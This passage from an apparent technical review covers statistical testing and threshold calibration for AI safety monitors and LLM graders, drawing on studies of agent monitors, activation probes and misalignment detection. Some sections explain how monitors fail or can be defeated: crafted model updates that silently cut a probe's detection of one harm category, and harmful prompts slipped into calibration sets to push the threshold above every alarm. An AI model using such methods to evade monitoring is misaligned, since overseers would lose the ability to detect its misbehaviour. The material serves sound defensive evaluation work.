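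Here n is the number of responses that only the grader labels, while n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of real failures and sound responses in the set that people label. If n is 10,000, n₁ is 100 and n₀ is 1,000, the cut-off in the example is 5.5% instead of 6.7%. A model would need a true failure rate of about 0.6% to have an even chance of passing. Nearly all of the margin comes from uncertainty about the grader's false positive rate.

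Feng and colleagues prove that the risk of wrongly passing a model is at most 5% plus an error term that shrinks as all three numbers grow. The 5% limit is therefore not exact for small samples, and they say the approximation may be less precise when calibration sets are extremely small or failures are rare.

They also work out when using a grader is better than using the human labels alone, which it isn't in the example. For a model with a true failure rate of 1% and a limit of 2%, a grader that flags 90% of failures would need a false positive rate below about 0.45% to make the test more powerful. Developers with a strict limit may therefore get a more powerful test from a modest number of human labels than from thousands of labels by a fairly good grader.

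Feng and colleagues tried the method on small models that classify toxic comments and hate speech, and on a chat model's responses to prompts from a safety dataset, with larger Llama models as graders. The method kept the risk of wrongly passing a model at the intended 5%, and with accurate graders it passed more sound models than a test on human labels alone. Prediction-powered inference, which also combines human and grader labels but doesn't model the grader's error rates, usually passed even more sound models. None of the methods did as well as an ideal test that used the grader's true error rates.

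*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, estimates the failure rate and the grader's two rates together. It restricts the grader's rates to ranges that are plausible given the human labels. This introduces some bias but reduces noise, and it lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that also treated all responses as one group. Letting the grader's accuracy vary with its confidence lowered the error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when there were few human labels.

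To find grading errors, developers need a sample of cases labelled by both the grader and a careful human, including cases the grader passed. If they check only the cases it flagged, they will find its false alarms but not the failures it missed. They should also record the grader's version and instructions. When Feng and colleagues changed a grader's prompt, both of its error rates changed.

### Broken runs counted as misses

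Monitors sometimes return no score. In METR's test, some transcripts were too long for the monitor to read, and METR counted each of these as if the monitor had given a probability of 0. This affected 23% of runs for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.7% for DeepSeek R1 and less than 4% for every other monitor.

Suppose the monitor in the running example cannot read 23 of its 100 planted cases and catches 71 of the other 77, or 92%. Counting the unread cases as misses lowers its catch rate to 71%, well below the 90% pass mark. A monitor that read all 100 transcripts and failed to recognise 29 problems would get the same score.

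A score of 0 does not show whether the monitor read the transcript, because monitors also give 0 to some transcripts they have read. In METR's test, GPT-4 Turbo read a transcript in which the agent downloaded and ran a tool for finding security weaknesses, and gave it a probability of 0. A better monitor might have caught that case. Unread transcripts require a monitor that accepts longer inputs or software that divides the transcript into parts, which METR planned to add. Lowering the alarm threshold would produce more false alarms without catching any unread transcripts, unless the threshold reached 0.

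Most of the unread transcripts came from agents whose reasoning the monitor could see, because the reasoning made the transcripts longer. Including this extra evidence could therefore make a weak monitor look worse. When METR kept only the transcripts that every monitor could read, agents with visible reasoning were easier to monitor. But those transcripts were shorter, and METR suspected they were also easier to judge.

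Leaving out unread cases can therefore make a monitor look too good. In the example, if the monitor had read everything, its catch rate would have been between 71% and 94%, depending on how many of the 23 unread cases it caught. If the deployed monitor also cannot read long transcripts and lets them through, 71% is the right figure for the system in service, but not for the monitor's ability to recognise problems.

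When long inputs are cut short, the problem can go unnoticed because the monitor still returns a score. Beno tested this by keeping only the beginning of 20 actions longer than 16 kibibytes (about 16,000 characters). Ten models had caught every violation in the full versions, but their detection rates all fell to 65.2%. The identical drop suggests that the missing text was responsible, and that switching between those models would not have helped.

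Missing results can also look like success. One of Gao's experiments had too few harmless calibration cases to set a threshold with the required confidence, so the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao reported that the monitor had abstained, rather than reporting a false positive rate of zero.

Developers can avoid these mistakes by recording what happened to each planned run separately from its score, and leaving the score blank if the monitor did not produce one. They can then report coverage, which *From Evidence to Action* (2026) defines as the number of scored runs divided by the number planned. Coverage in that study's additional experiments was 99.5% (2,062 of 2,073). In the running example, it would be 77% for the planted cases, and a reader would know to look for the other 23 before concluding that the monitor had become worse.

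The record should also give the reason for each missing score, because some failures belong in the result. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents speed up software, replaces runs that fail because of a service outage but counts an agent's own timeouts and memory failures against it. For 768 scored runs, it reports 215 model connection failures and 108 cancelled runs, among others.

Retrying a run because the agent answered poorly would amount to keeping the best of several attempts, so *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) retries only infrastructure failures. It publishes results with and without the retries.

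If the cause remains unclear, developers can calculate the result with and without the affected runs. *Prefix Visibility Ratio* (2026) did this for a detector of network attacks after finding nine runs in which its main signals had stayed at zero throughout the attack. Leaving them out raised the detection rate only from 93.46% to 93.85%, so whether those runs were broken or real misses made little difference to the result.

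## Telling a failed test from a real problem

After a monitor fails a test, developers have to decide whether to repair it, retest it or leave it alone. The chance that the monitor is really faulty depends on how common faults are and how often the test is wrong. If faults are rare, most failures can come from working monitors even when the test is fairly good.

### What one failure means

Suppose developers test a monitor after every update to the AI system, and 5% of updates really damage it. The test fails 90% of damaged monitors and 18% of sound ones. In the running example, where the pass mark is 90 catches out of 100, these are roughly the failure rates of monitors with true catch rates of 85% and 92%. Over 1,000 updates, the average results would be:

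| | Test fails | Test passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged monitor | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Sound monitor | 171 | 779 | 950 |

Only 45 of the 216 failures come from damaged monitors, so one failure means a 21% chance of damage. Bayes' rule gives the same answer using odds, meaning the chance of damage divided by the chance of no damage:

odds after a failure = odds before × (failure rate of damaged monitors / failure rate of sound monitors).

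Here the odds of a real problem after one failed test are 5/95 × 0.90/0.18, or about 0.26, which is a probability of 21%. A failure on a second, independent test multiplies the odds by five again and raises the probability to 57%. A third independent failure raises it to 87%. If the second test passes instead, the probability falls to 3%.

The starting figure of 5% matters as much as the quality of the test. In the second phase of Shire and Kim's experiment, three of nine updates at least doubled or halved a probe's false positive rate. If a third of updates caused damage, a single failure of the test above would mean a 71% chance that the update had caused damage. Developers can get a better starting figure by recording what each investigation finds and what kind of update came before it.

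A 21% chance of damage is still worth investigating, since the chance after a pass is only 0.6%. Software engineers have more experience of this problem. *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (2023), a study of the Chromium web browser, counted an average of 250 flaky tests per build, but only one test per failing build that revealed a real fault. An engineer would therefore be right to doubt any single failure, but tools designed to recognise flaky tests also labelled 76.2% of the failures caused by real faults as flaky. A test's record of flakiness was not a safe guide either, because 1,974 builds contained a test that revealed a real fault in that build but was flaky in others.

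### Why a rerun may add little

The rise from 21% to 57% holds only if the second result is independent of the first, meaning that a sound monitor that failed once by chance is no more likely to fail again than any other sound monitor. Rerunning the same planted cases usually breaks this condition, because a set that happened to contain many hard cases is just as hard the second time.

If the monitor always gives the same scores to the same transcripts, the rerun is certain to fail, so the chance of damage stays at 21%. Suppose instead that the scores vary a little, and that among monitors that failed the first test, 90% of the sound ones and 98% of the damaged ones would fail the rerun. A second failure would then raise the chance of damage only to 22%.

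*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the variance of a test result into two parts. Data variance comes from which questions are in the test, and prediction variance comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. Repeating a test on the same questions reveals only the prediction variance, and averaging the repeats reduces only the prediction variance.

Some errors persist even with new cases. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that averaging within one test design reduces noise from the choice of items, prompt wording and repeated runs, but not the effect of a fixed choice, such as the model, the temperature or the scoring method. If a grader mislabels one kind of transcript, a second test with the same grader will probably repeat the error, so two failures will be weaker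 evidence than the calculation above suggests.

Reusing the same cases helps show whether the monitor has changed. Suppose an old version caught 72 of 100 stored cases and the new version catches 64. If the new version misses nine cases that the old one caught and catches one that the old one missed, that is good evidence of a change. A split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time if each changed verdict were equally likely to go either way. If the new version loses 20 catches and gains 12, the total also falls by eight, but the evidence is weaker because a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time.

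In one of Wang's examples, a coding test with 164 questions, the smallest difference that could be detected between two models was about 11 percentage points when they answered separate sets of questions. Using the same questions for both models and averaging repeated answers reduced this to between 2 and 4 points.

The drug industry calls repeating a test until it passes "testing into compliance", and Pharmaceutical Technology Europe's *FDA's new guidance for industry* (2007) cites a 1993 US court case against Barr Laboratories as a warning against it. A monitor with a true catch rate of 86% passes about 16% of tests with fresh cases, so it has a 58% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Developers should therefore fix the number of retests in advance and count every result.

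### An order for the checks

Drug manufacturers also have to investigate failed tests. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) tells them to check the measurement first, if possible on the same prepared samples. If they find no clear laboratory error, they move on to a full investigation that covers production and sampling. They should not blame the laboratory unless the investigation clearly establishes what went wrong there.

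Developers can investigate a failed monitoring test in a similar order:

1. Score the same transcripts again with the same monitor, settings and threshold. If the count returns to its usual level, the likely cause is unstable or missing scores in the first run. If the count stays low, that rules out a one-off fault in the run, but not an unlucky set of cases.
2. Read the missed cases, starting with those closest to the threshold. Wrong labels, missing scores and shortened transcripts should show up here. If the new misses are far below the threshold, a small shift in scores cannot explain them.
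3. Compare the distribution of scores with that from the last test the monitor passed, separately for planted and harmless cases. If both groups have moved by a similar amount, the threshold is probably out of date. If the harmless scores have stayed where they were, a common shift is not the explanation.
4. Calculate the false positive rate and the catch rate at every possible threshold. If some threshold meets both requirements, the monitor still ranks these cases well enough. If none does, moving the threshold cannot make it pass on these cases.
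5. Reset the threshold on fresh harmless cases, and measure the false positive rate on others. If the rate is on target, a wrongly set threshold can no longer explain a failure.
6. Test the monitor at the new threshold on fresh planted cases. A pass suggests that the old threshold or an unlucky set of cases caused the original failure. Another failure rules out the old threshold and makes bad luck less likely.

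The first four steps take little work because they use transcripts the developers already have. The last two need new cases because a threshold chosen to suit the old planted cases would perform better on those than on others. The fourth step needs more than the AUROC, since a monitor with a high AUROC can still catch few cases at a strict threshold.

Suppose the monitor in the running example catches 84 cases again on the rerun, while its previous version catches 92 of the same transcripts, so the monitor has changed. Its scores for planted and harmless cases have fallen by about the same amount, and a lower threshold would restore 92 catches with 10 false alarms. The developers reset the threshold on fresh harmless cases, and the monitor then catches 91 of 100 new planted cases. An out-of-date threshold is the most likely explanation, although the monitor could have passed this test by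 luck.

If the previous version of the monitor also catches only 84, the update did not cause the drop. The transcripts must be harder than last month's, perhaps because the AI system has become better at hiding what it does, or because this set of tasks is more difficult. To find out which, developers can have the previous AI system attempt the same tasks and compare how often the monitor catches each system.

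### Three faults with different repairs

Gao gives three reasons why a monitor that ranks cases well may still fail at a strict threshold. The developers may have too few harmless cases to set a threshold, the monitor may separate cases poorly among the highest scores, or the calibration may not carry over to the cases in the test. Collecting more calibration cases of the same kind reliably fixes only the shortage.

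One of Gao's monitors, which watched web-browsing agents and had an AUROC of 0.87, never raised an alarm because the calibration set had too few harmless cases. Gao wanted 95% confidence that the true false positive rate was at most 5%. If the threshold is set at one of the harmless scores in the calibration set, with an alarm only above it, choosing the highest score gives this confidence with the fewest cases. That threshold is still too low if the set contains none of the highest-scoring 5% of all harmless cases, which has probability 0.95ᵐ for m independent cases.

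The probability is 31% for the 23 cases Gao had, and it first falls below 5% at 59 cases. A 10% limit on false alarms would need 29 cases, and a 1% limit would need 299.

A monitor that predicts whether a language model will refuse a request failed its test mainly because it separated refusals poorly from other requests, too many of which scored as high as the refusals it missed. Gao had 372 calibration cases without a refusal, and the monitor's AUROC was 0.934. At the 5% setting, it caught 72% of refusals, short of the 80% pass mark. Gao had made the threshold stricter to allow for the limited size of the calibration set, but removing that allowance raised the catch rate only to 75%.

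At the 10% setting, the same change raised the catch rate from 78% to 81%, but the false positive rate reached 11.4%. Limited calibration data was therefore part of the problem at this setting.

Gao also attributes the low catch rate of the monitor for high-stakes inputs to overlapping scores, but the cause is less clear for this monitor. It had only 69 harmless calibration cases, so its 5% threshold had to be the highest harmless score. The false positive rate in the test was 0.7%, far below the 5% limit, so an unnecessarily strict threshold may explain some of the misses.

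Calibration did not carry over to the test cases in Gao's test of agents exposed to hidden instructions. The limit on false alarms was 10%, but 14 of 75 harmless cases raised an alarm. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same population, the probability of at least that many alarms would have been about 0.2%. The monitor also caught only two of 38 problem cases at the 5% setting.

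A monitor can also miss real problems when its calibration does not carry over to a new setting. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that checks a model's activations for signs of misalignment during fine-tuning. The monitor was calibrated on LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints (saved versions of the model) in new LoRA runs. On runs that updated all the weights, its AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.93, but it missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints at the old threshold.

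Nghiem and colleagues found that recalibration could not restore a similarly good balance between misses and false alarms when the models were already misaligned before fine-tuning.

### Comparing checks after an update

Shire and Kim measured how well several quick checks detect when an update has made a threshold unreliable. They used 156 combinations of update, dataset and network layer from their first phase. They counted a combination as damaged if its false positive rate at the old threshold had at least doubled or at least halved. On average, about 103 of the 156 were damaged.

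The ranking rule flags an update if the probe's AUROC crosses either of the limits that Duan used for serious damage. The other three checks score stored harmless prompts before and after the update:

- The estimated-rate check takes the mean and standard deviation of the scores, treats the scores as normally distributed, and calculates how the share at or above the threshold has changed.
- The direct count compares how many of the prompts actually raise an alarm.
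- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test looks for any difference between the two distributions of scores.

In the table, the last two columns apply Bayes' rule to Shire and Kim's results, assuming that 5% of updates cause damage.

| Check | Damaged combinations flagged | Undamaged combinations cleared | Chance of damage after a flag | Chance of damage after no flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking rule | 1.9% | 100% | 100%, from two flags | 4.9% |
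| Estimated false positive rate | 91.8% | 89.8% | 32% | 0.5% |
| Direct count | 93.6% | 88.6% | 30% | 0.4% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% | 10% | 0.3% |

A clean result from the ranking rule is almost no evidence against damage here, because it lowers the chance of damage only from 5% to 4.9%. The rule is still a sensible check for a probe that has become worse at ranking, which was common after fine-tuning in Duan's study. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detects nearly all the damage but also flags almost half of the undamaged combinations, because a real change in the scores may move few harmless prompts across the threshold.

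Even the direct count is sometimes wrong. Only about ten of the 1,000 stored prompts raised an alarm before each update, so chance affects the comparison. Shire and Kim also judged damage on a different set of harmless prompts. Combinations close to the cut-off are the hardest to classify. For the update to Qwen2.5, which multiplied the false positive rate at the main layer by 1.6, the estimated-rate check flagged only about one of the three layers that counted as damaged.

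The percentages in the last two columns are illustrations, not forecasts, partly because layers of the same model are not independent.

Checks that use only harmless prompts can also miss a loss of detection. Shire and Kim built updates that lowered a probe's scores for one category of harmful prompt and left its other scores nearly unchanged. For one of the three categories they targeted, three of five attempts cut detection by at least 10 percentage points without triggering the ranking rule or the estimated-rate check.

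A check using a small set of labelled harmful prompts, 47 to 99 per category, did reveal the loss. With the stronger version of the attack, it flagged all eight models in which detection of the targeted category had fallen that far. Shire and Kim designed the check after seeing the attack results, and no attacker tried to evade it, so its perfect record probably overstates how well it works. Still, the result is a good reason to end an investigation with planted cases from every category that matters.

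The cases used to reset a threshold must also all be harmless. When Shire and Kim put ten high-scoring harmful prompts in a calibration set of 1,000, the reset threshold was so high that the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. A retest at that threshold would fail badly even though the probe's ranking had not changed.

### When no threshold would help

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes automated judges for which moving the threshold does not help. Researchers often use language models to judge whether an attack has made another model produce harmful text. The study compared the verdicts of four such judges with human labels on 6,642 responses, covering five kinds of attack on four open models.

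One of the judges, JailJudge, performed close to chance on responses from Llama-3.1-8B, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.64 depending on the attack. Even 0.64 is far too low for a strict threshold. If the scores of harmful and harmless responses were normally distributed with equal spread, a judge with that AUROC would catch about 13% of harmful responses at a 5% false positive rate. To catch 90%, it would have to flag about 78% of harmless ones. The developers would discover this in the fourth step of the investigation and know that they needed a different judge.

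These figures probably understate how well the judges would do on a full set of responses. To save effort, the researchers had people label only responses that another automated judge had already classed as harmful. This removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to recognise as harmless.

The study also found that agreement between judges was a poor guide to whether they were right. For several kinds of request, the judges were nearly unanimous but consistently disagreed with people, and averaging their scores did not fix this. A developer who confirms a failure with a second automated judge may therefore be counting the same mistake twice, in which case the calculation that raised the chance of damage to 57% would not apply.

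### Where a real problem begins

The calculation with Bayes' rule treated every monitor as either damaged or sound. But the underlying quantity is often a continuous rate, and someone has to choose the rate that counts as a problem. Nghiem and colleagues had to make this choice for emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task, such as giving bad medical advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated tasks. At each checkpoint, they asked the model 72 questions and had GPT-4o grade the answers. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than a chosen share of the scorable answers were misaligned.

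They compared limits from 1% to 20% on 624 calibration checkpoints. Two of the candidates were nearly tied on F0.5, a summary similar to F1 that gives more weight to avoiding false alarms:

| Limit on misaligned answers | Checkpoints called dangerous | Missed by the monitor | False positive rate | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 188 | 16.0% | 1.4% | 93.6% |
| 6% | 167 | 8.4% | 2.2% | 93.4% |

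The monitor predicts the share of misaligned answers and raises an alarm when its prediction exceeds the same limit. Its predictions were identical in both rows, yet raising the limit from 5% to 6% nearly halved the miss rate. A test that required a miss rate of at most 10% would have failed the monitor at the 5% limit and passed it at 6%.

Nghiem and colleagues chose 6%, mainly because it gave a lower miss rate. Defining a problem partly by how well the monitor finds it makes the monitor look better. But they used only calibration data to make the choice, and they also argued that 6% lies between the roughly 1.4% expected from noise in the original models and the roughly 8% at which misaligned behaviour becomes noticeable.

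If all 72 answers can be scored, one answer can determine whether the two limits give the same result. Four misaligned answers make 5.6%, which is dangerous under the 5% limit but safe under the 6% limit. Five make 6.9%, which is dangerous under both. The models also answered with deliberate randomness, so another run could give a different count. If each answer independently had an 8% chance of being misaligned, a checkpoint would still be classed as safe under the 6% limit about 31% of the time.

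Many of the monitor's apparent errors were close to the 6% limit. In one experiment on new data, it missed six dangerous checkpoints, all with measured rates of misaligned answers between 6.06% and 8.33%. In the main test, it raised false alarms on five of 251 safe checkpoints, all from training runs that later went above 6%. Those alarms counted as errors because the model had not yet given enough misaligned answers to cross the limit.

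## Setting the alarm threshold

Developers usually choose an alarm threshold by scoring harmless cases and limiting how many of them raise an alarm. Harmless cases are easier to collect than problem cases, and false alarms take up reviewers' time. The limit has to hold for new traffic, but the scored cases are only a sample, so the false alarm rate on new traffic is uncertain. Some methods ignore this uncertainty, while others make the threshold stricter to allow for it.

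Suppose the developers have 200 independent harmless cases and want a false positive rate of at most 5%. The monitor raises an alarm only when a score is above the threshold, and no two scores are equal. The table compares three methods of setting the threshold. Its averages and probabilities are taken over many possible calibration sets.

| Method | Calibration cases allowed above the threshold | Average true false positive rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% |
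|---|---|---|---|
| Plain quantile | 10 | 5.5% | 58% |
| Conformal risk control | 9 | 5.0% | 45% |
| High-confidence threshold, 95% | 4 | 2.5% | 3% |

### The plain quantile

The plain quantile is the lowest threshold that at most 5% of the calibration scores exceed. Here it is the 11th-highest of the 200 scores, with ten above it. A new harmless score is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined ranking, 11 of which are above the threshold. The average false positive rate is therefore 11/201, or about 5.5%, slightly over the limit.

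In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) showed how often this method misses its target. They simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases each, about half of them harmless, and used each dataset to set a threshold for a 5% false positive rate. Because they had chosen the score distributions, they knew the true false positive rate at every threshold. Only about half of the thresholds kept the true rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the error rate over several parts of the data, did no better.

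### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, correct for the size of the sample by counting the next case as a false alarm before it arrives. If k of the n calibration cases are above the threshold, the rule requires

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the limit on the false positive rate. With 200 cases and a 5% limit, nine alarms give 10/201, or 4.98%, which is allowed. Ten alarms give 5.47%, which is not.

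The proof assumes only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. The new case is then equally likely to have any of the 201 ranks, so the chance that it is among the ten highest is at most 10/201. This holds for any score distribution, however good or bad the monitor is.

The limit holds on average, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) stresses that the average is taken over both the calibration data and the new case. A developer has only one calibration set, and in the example there is a 45% chance that its threshold gives a true rate above 5%. An experiment by Angelopoulos and colleagues shows the same kind of variation. They set a threshold so that a model would miss at most 10% of polyp pixels in medical images. Over 1,000 random divisions of the data, the model missed 9.87% on average, with a standard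 deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many divisions were over the limit. Some of that variation came from the choice of the 781 test images rather than from the threshold.

The method also requires an error that never rises as the threshold becomes stricter. The false positive rate meets this requirement, but the share of alarms that are false can rise, because a stricter threshold can remove a larger proportion of the true alarms than of the false ones. For errors that can rise, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the method can miss its target by almost any amount.

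### High-confidence thresholds

A stricter method limits the chance that the calibration set produces a bad threshold. Suppose the developers place the threshold at the r-th highest of n harmless scores. Let q be the score above which a share α of all harmless cases fall. The true false positive rate is too high only if the threshold is below q, which happens when fewer than r calibration scores are above q.

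Each calibration score is above q with probability α, independently of the others, so the number above q follows the binomial distribution:

Pr(true rate > α) = Σ C(n, j) × αʲ × (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = 0 to r − 1.

The developers choose the largest r for which this sum is at most δ, the risk they accept. With n = 200, α = 5% and δ = 5%, the sum is 2.6% for r = 5 and 6.2% for r = 6. They therefore use the fifth-highest score as the threshold, which leaves four cases above it. Tied scores can only lower the true risk, provided that a score equal to the threshold doesn't raise an alarm.

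When Tong and colleagues applied this rule to their simulated datasets, at least 95% of the thresholds met the 5% limit. The rule requires calibration cases that the developers did not use to train the monitor, because a probe may give its own harmless training examples unusually low scores, and a threshold based on those scores would be too low for new cases.

The added confidence lowers the detection rate somewhat. With 1,000 harmless cases and a 1% limit, as in the running example, the rule allows only four calibration cases above the threshold, and the actual false positive rate averages 0.5%. If harmless and planted scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a monitor that catches 92% of planted cases at a 1% false positive rate catches about 88% at 0.5%. It would then fail a test that requires catching 90 of 100 planted cases about two times in three, mostly because the developers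 had too little calibration data. With 10,000 harmless cases, the rule allows 83 above the threshold, and the monitor catches about 91% of planted cases.

The 5% risk also applies to each calibration separately. A team that recalibrates every month on fresh cases could have up to a 46% chance of setting at least one threshold too low over a year.

### The smallest usable calibration set

Gao's minimum of 59 harmless cases for a 5% limit comes from the same sum. At the highest calibration score, r = 1 and the sum reduces to (1 − α)ⁿ, which is at most δ if

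n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

Conformal risk control needs fewer cases because, with no alarms, it requires only that 1/(n + 1) ≤ α. The table gives the minimum number of cases for each method, using 95% confidence for the stricter one.

| Limit on false positives | Minimum for conformal risk control | Minimum for 95% confidence | Average true rate at the 95% minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 3.3% |
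| 5% | 19 | 59 | 1.7% |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 0.33% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 0.03% |

Tong and colleagues also give 59 for a 5% limit. Their text gives 45 for a 10% limit at 95% confidence and 29 for a 5% limit at 90% confidence, but their formula gives 29 and 45, respectively.

A developer with only the minimum number of harmless runs has to use a threshold that is, on average, about three times as strict as the limit requires. METR had 120 harmless runs, twice the minimum, and they gave noisy thresholds at 5%. The rule would still allow only one of those runs to exceed the threshold.

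These minimums are for independent cases, so near-identical variants of one task add little. Gao's monitor for web-browsing agents had too few independent cases to meet them. The test set of its benchmark, ST-WebAgentBench, contained 2,237 scored actions, but these came from a small number of task templates, and only 28 of those templates had harmless runs. The calibration set had 23 templates with harmless runs.

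With 23 cases, even using the highest score as the threshold gives 95% confidence only that the true false-alarm rate is below about 12%, so Gao's rule set no threshold at either the 5% or the 10% limit. Without a threshold, the monitor's zero false alarms don't show that it worked. Conformal risk control would have accepted the highest score as a threshold for the 5% limit, despite the 31% chance that the true rate was above 5%.

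### Thresholds for text as it is written

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested conformal and high-confidence thresholds on monitors that check a language model's output as the model writes it. After each step, a second model scores how safe or correct the output looks, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time this score falls below the threshold. They counted an alarm anywhere in a good output as one false alarm, so their limits on false alarms apply to whole outputs rather than single steps.

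| Output | Problem to detect | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions to MATH problems by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral 7B | Wrong answer | A model trained to judge steps of mathematical reasoning |
| Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, in which people try to provoke harmful replies | Successful attack | Llama Guard, a general safety classifier |
| FineHarm, a set of single exchanges | Harmful reply | A small model trained on FineHarm to judge text token by token |

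Haiku solved 90% of the mathematics problems and Mistral solved 26%, so the monitor had to work both when errors were rare and when they were common.

The researchers compared these simple thresholds with two versions of e-valuator, a more complex method. At each step, it estimates how much more likely the scores so far would be for a bad output than for a good one. One version raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% limit. In theory, this keeps the false alarm rate within the limit however long the output is. The other version sets the cut-off from extra calibration data, with a high-confidence guarantee.

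Of the two simple thresholds, the conformal one kept false alarms within its limits on average, and the other did so with high confidence. The only violations came from the first version of e-valuator, on Mistral's solutions at limits of 5% and 10%. Its guarantee assumes an exact ratio, so errors in estimating it may explain the violations.

No method was best at detection in every test. On the mathematics problems, the conformal threshold caught more wrong answers than the high-confidence one, as expected from a less strict threshold. The second version of e-valuator caught the most attacks in the red-teaming conversations, and the simple thresholds did best on FineHarm.

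The simple thresholds raised their alarms earlier. On the mathematics problems, their alarms came about halfway through the solution on average, and e-valuator's came considerably later. But each average includes only the wrong answers that the monitor caught. A monitor that also catches errors visible only near the end will have a longer average delay, even if it is just as fast on the other errors.

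The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of method. On FineHarm, where the scoring model had been trained for the task, the monitors caught nearly every harmful reply. With Llama Guard's scores on the red-teaming conversations, the simple thresholds caught less than 80% of successful attacks at every false alarm limit. Schirmer and colleagues also scored Mistral's solutions without a separate model, using the probability Mistral assigned to its least likely token in each step. At a false alarm limit of about 30%, the monitors caught around half of the wrong answers with this score, compared with more than 90% with the separate scoring model.

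These tests took calibration and test cases from the same datasets, so they show that the methods work when their assumptions hold. They also used limits of 5% or higher, and a 1% limit would need far more data.

### When new traffic differs from the calibration set

Gao ran experiments in which the test cases could differ from the calibration cases. The table gives the results for three monitors that read a model's activations, with a 10% limit on false alarms and 95% confidence.

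| What the monitor looks for | Harmless calibration cases | Allowed above the threshold | Upper bound on the true rate | Rate in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | 69 | 2 | 8.84% | 1.99% |
| Coming refusals | 372 | 27 | 9.87% | 8.72% |
| Agents about to follow hidden instructions | 100 | 4 | 8.92% | 18.67% |

Some of the refusal monitor's test requests had also appeared in its training or calibration data. On the other requests, its false positive rate was 6.4%.

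The last row shows the monitor whose calibration did not carry over to its test on the AgentDojo benchmark. Its measured rate was about twice the upper bound, which is too large a gap to attribute to chance. The calibration and test sets contained different user tasks, and the harmless cases in the test set evidently scored higher than those in the calibration set.

A limit on the overall false alarm rate can also hide a high rate in one part of the traffic. At the 5% setting, another of Gao's AgentDojo monitors, which read only the visible record, raised false alarms on two of the 75 harmless cases, or 2.7%. Both were tasks involving the messaging service Slack, where the false alarm rate was 14.3%. Two alarms are too few to establish that Slack tasks were the cause. The calibration guarantee did not cover Slack tasks separately, so a developer who needs a limit for each kind of task needs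 enough harmless cases of each kind.

If the developers know how the mix of traffic has changed, they can reweight the calibration cases. For example, if long transcripts have become twice as common relative to short ones, each long transcript in the calibration set can count double. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their guarantee to this situation, provided the weights are right. Reweighting cannot help with a kind of case that the calibration set doesn't contain. If a tenth of new harmless traffic is of an unfamiliar kind that always raises an alarm, a 5% false positive rate rises to 14.5%.

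Angelopoulos and colleagues also give a bound for arbitrary changes, based on the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The bound adds this distance once for every calibration case. With 200 cases and a distance of only 0.001 for each, it rises from 5% to 25%. Developers rarely know the distance, so they have to measure the false positive rate on recent harmless traffic.

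### Resetting the threshold after an update

When the monitored model changes, developers can reset the threshold by running the old harmless calibration prompts through the new version and using the new scores. They need the prompts because the old scores came from the old model. In Shire and Kim's experiment, a reset took one pass of 1,000 prompts through the updated model, and the probe stayed the same.

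Resetting the threshold worked for all nine results in their first phase, including the update that had raised a false positive rate from 1% to 15%. The average rate was between 0.98 and 1.02 times the 1% target after a reset on stored prompts, and between 0.96 and 1.02 times with fresh prompts from the same population. These are averages over many divisions of the data, and a single reset on 1,000 prompts is as noisy as any other calibration of that size.

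Shire and Kim set the threshold at about the tenth-highest score and let a score equal to it raise an alarm. If no scores are tied, this gives the same average alarm rate as conformal risk control, but no high-confidence limit on that rate. Developers who want such a limit could apply the binomial rule to the new scores.

The prompts used to set the threshold must resemble the traffic the monitor will process. Shire and Kim cite concurrent work in which resetting the threshold on harmless inputs from a different population left the false positive rate off target. The jailbreak detector whose threshold was set on curated prompts had the same problem with real users' prompts. Stored prompts can also go out of date if people start using the AI system for something new, even if the reset corrects perfectly for the change of model.

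The prompts used to set the threshold must also come from a source that an attacker cannot alter. The ten harmful prompts disabled Shire and Kim's probe by using up the whole allowance of about ten alarms per 1,000 prompts, which pushed the threshold above every harmless score. In four of the nine results, just five such prompts lowered detection by at least 10 percentage points.

Live traffic is less reliable than stored prompts for setting the threshold because it contains an unknown number of harmful prompts. Shire and Kim tested a method that keeps the share of traffic raising an alarm the same before and after an update, and found that it makes a monitor less sensitive when attacks become more common. When 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after, the false positive rate was 0.98 to 1.09 times its target. When the harmful share rose from 1% to 5%, harmful prompts took up more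 of the fixed number of alarms and pushed the threshold higher. The false positive rate fell to between 0.12 and 0.31 times its target, and the probe caught only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts.

### Checking detection separately

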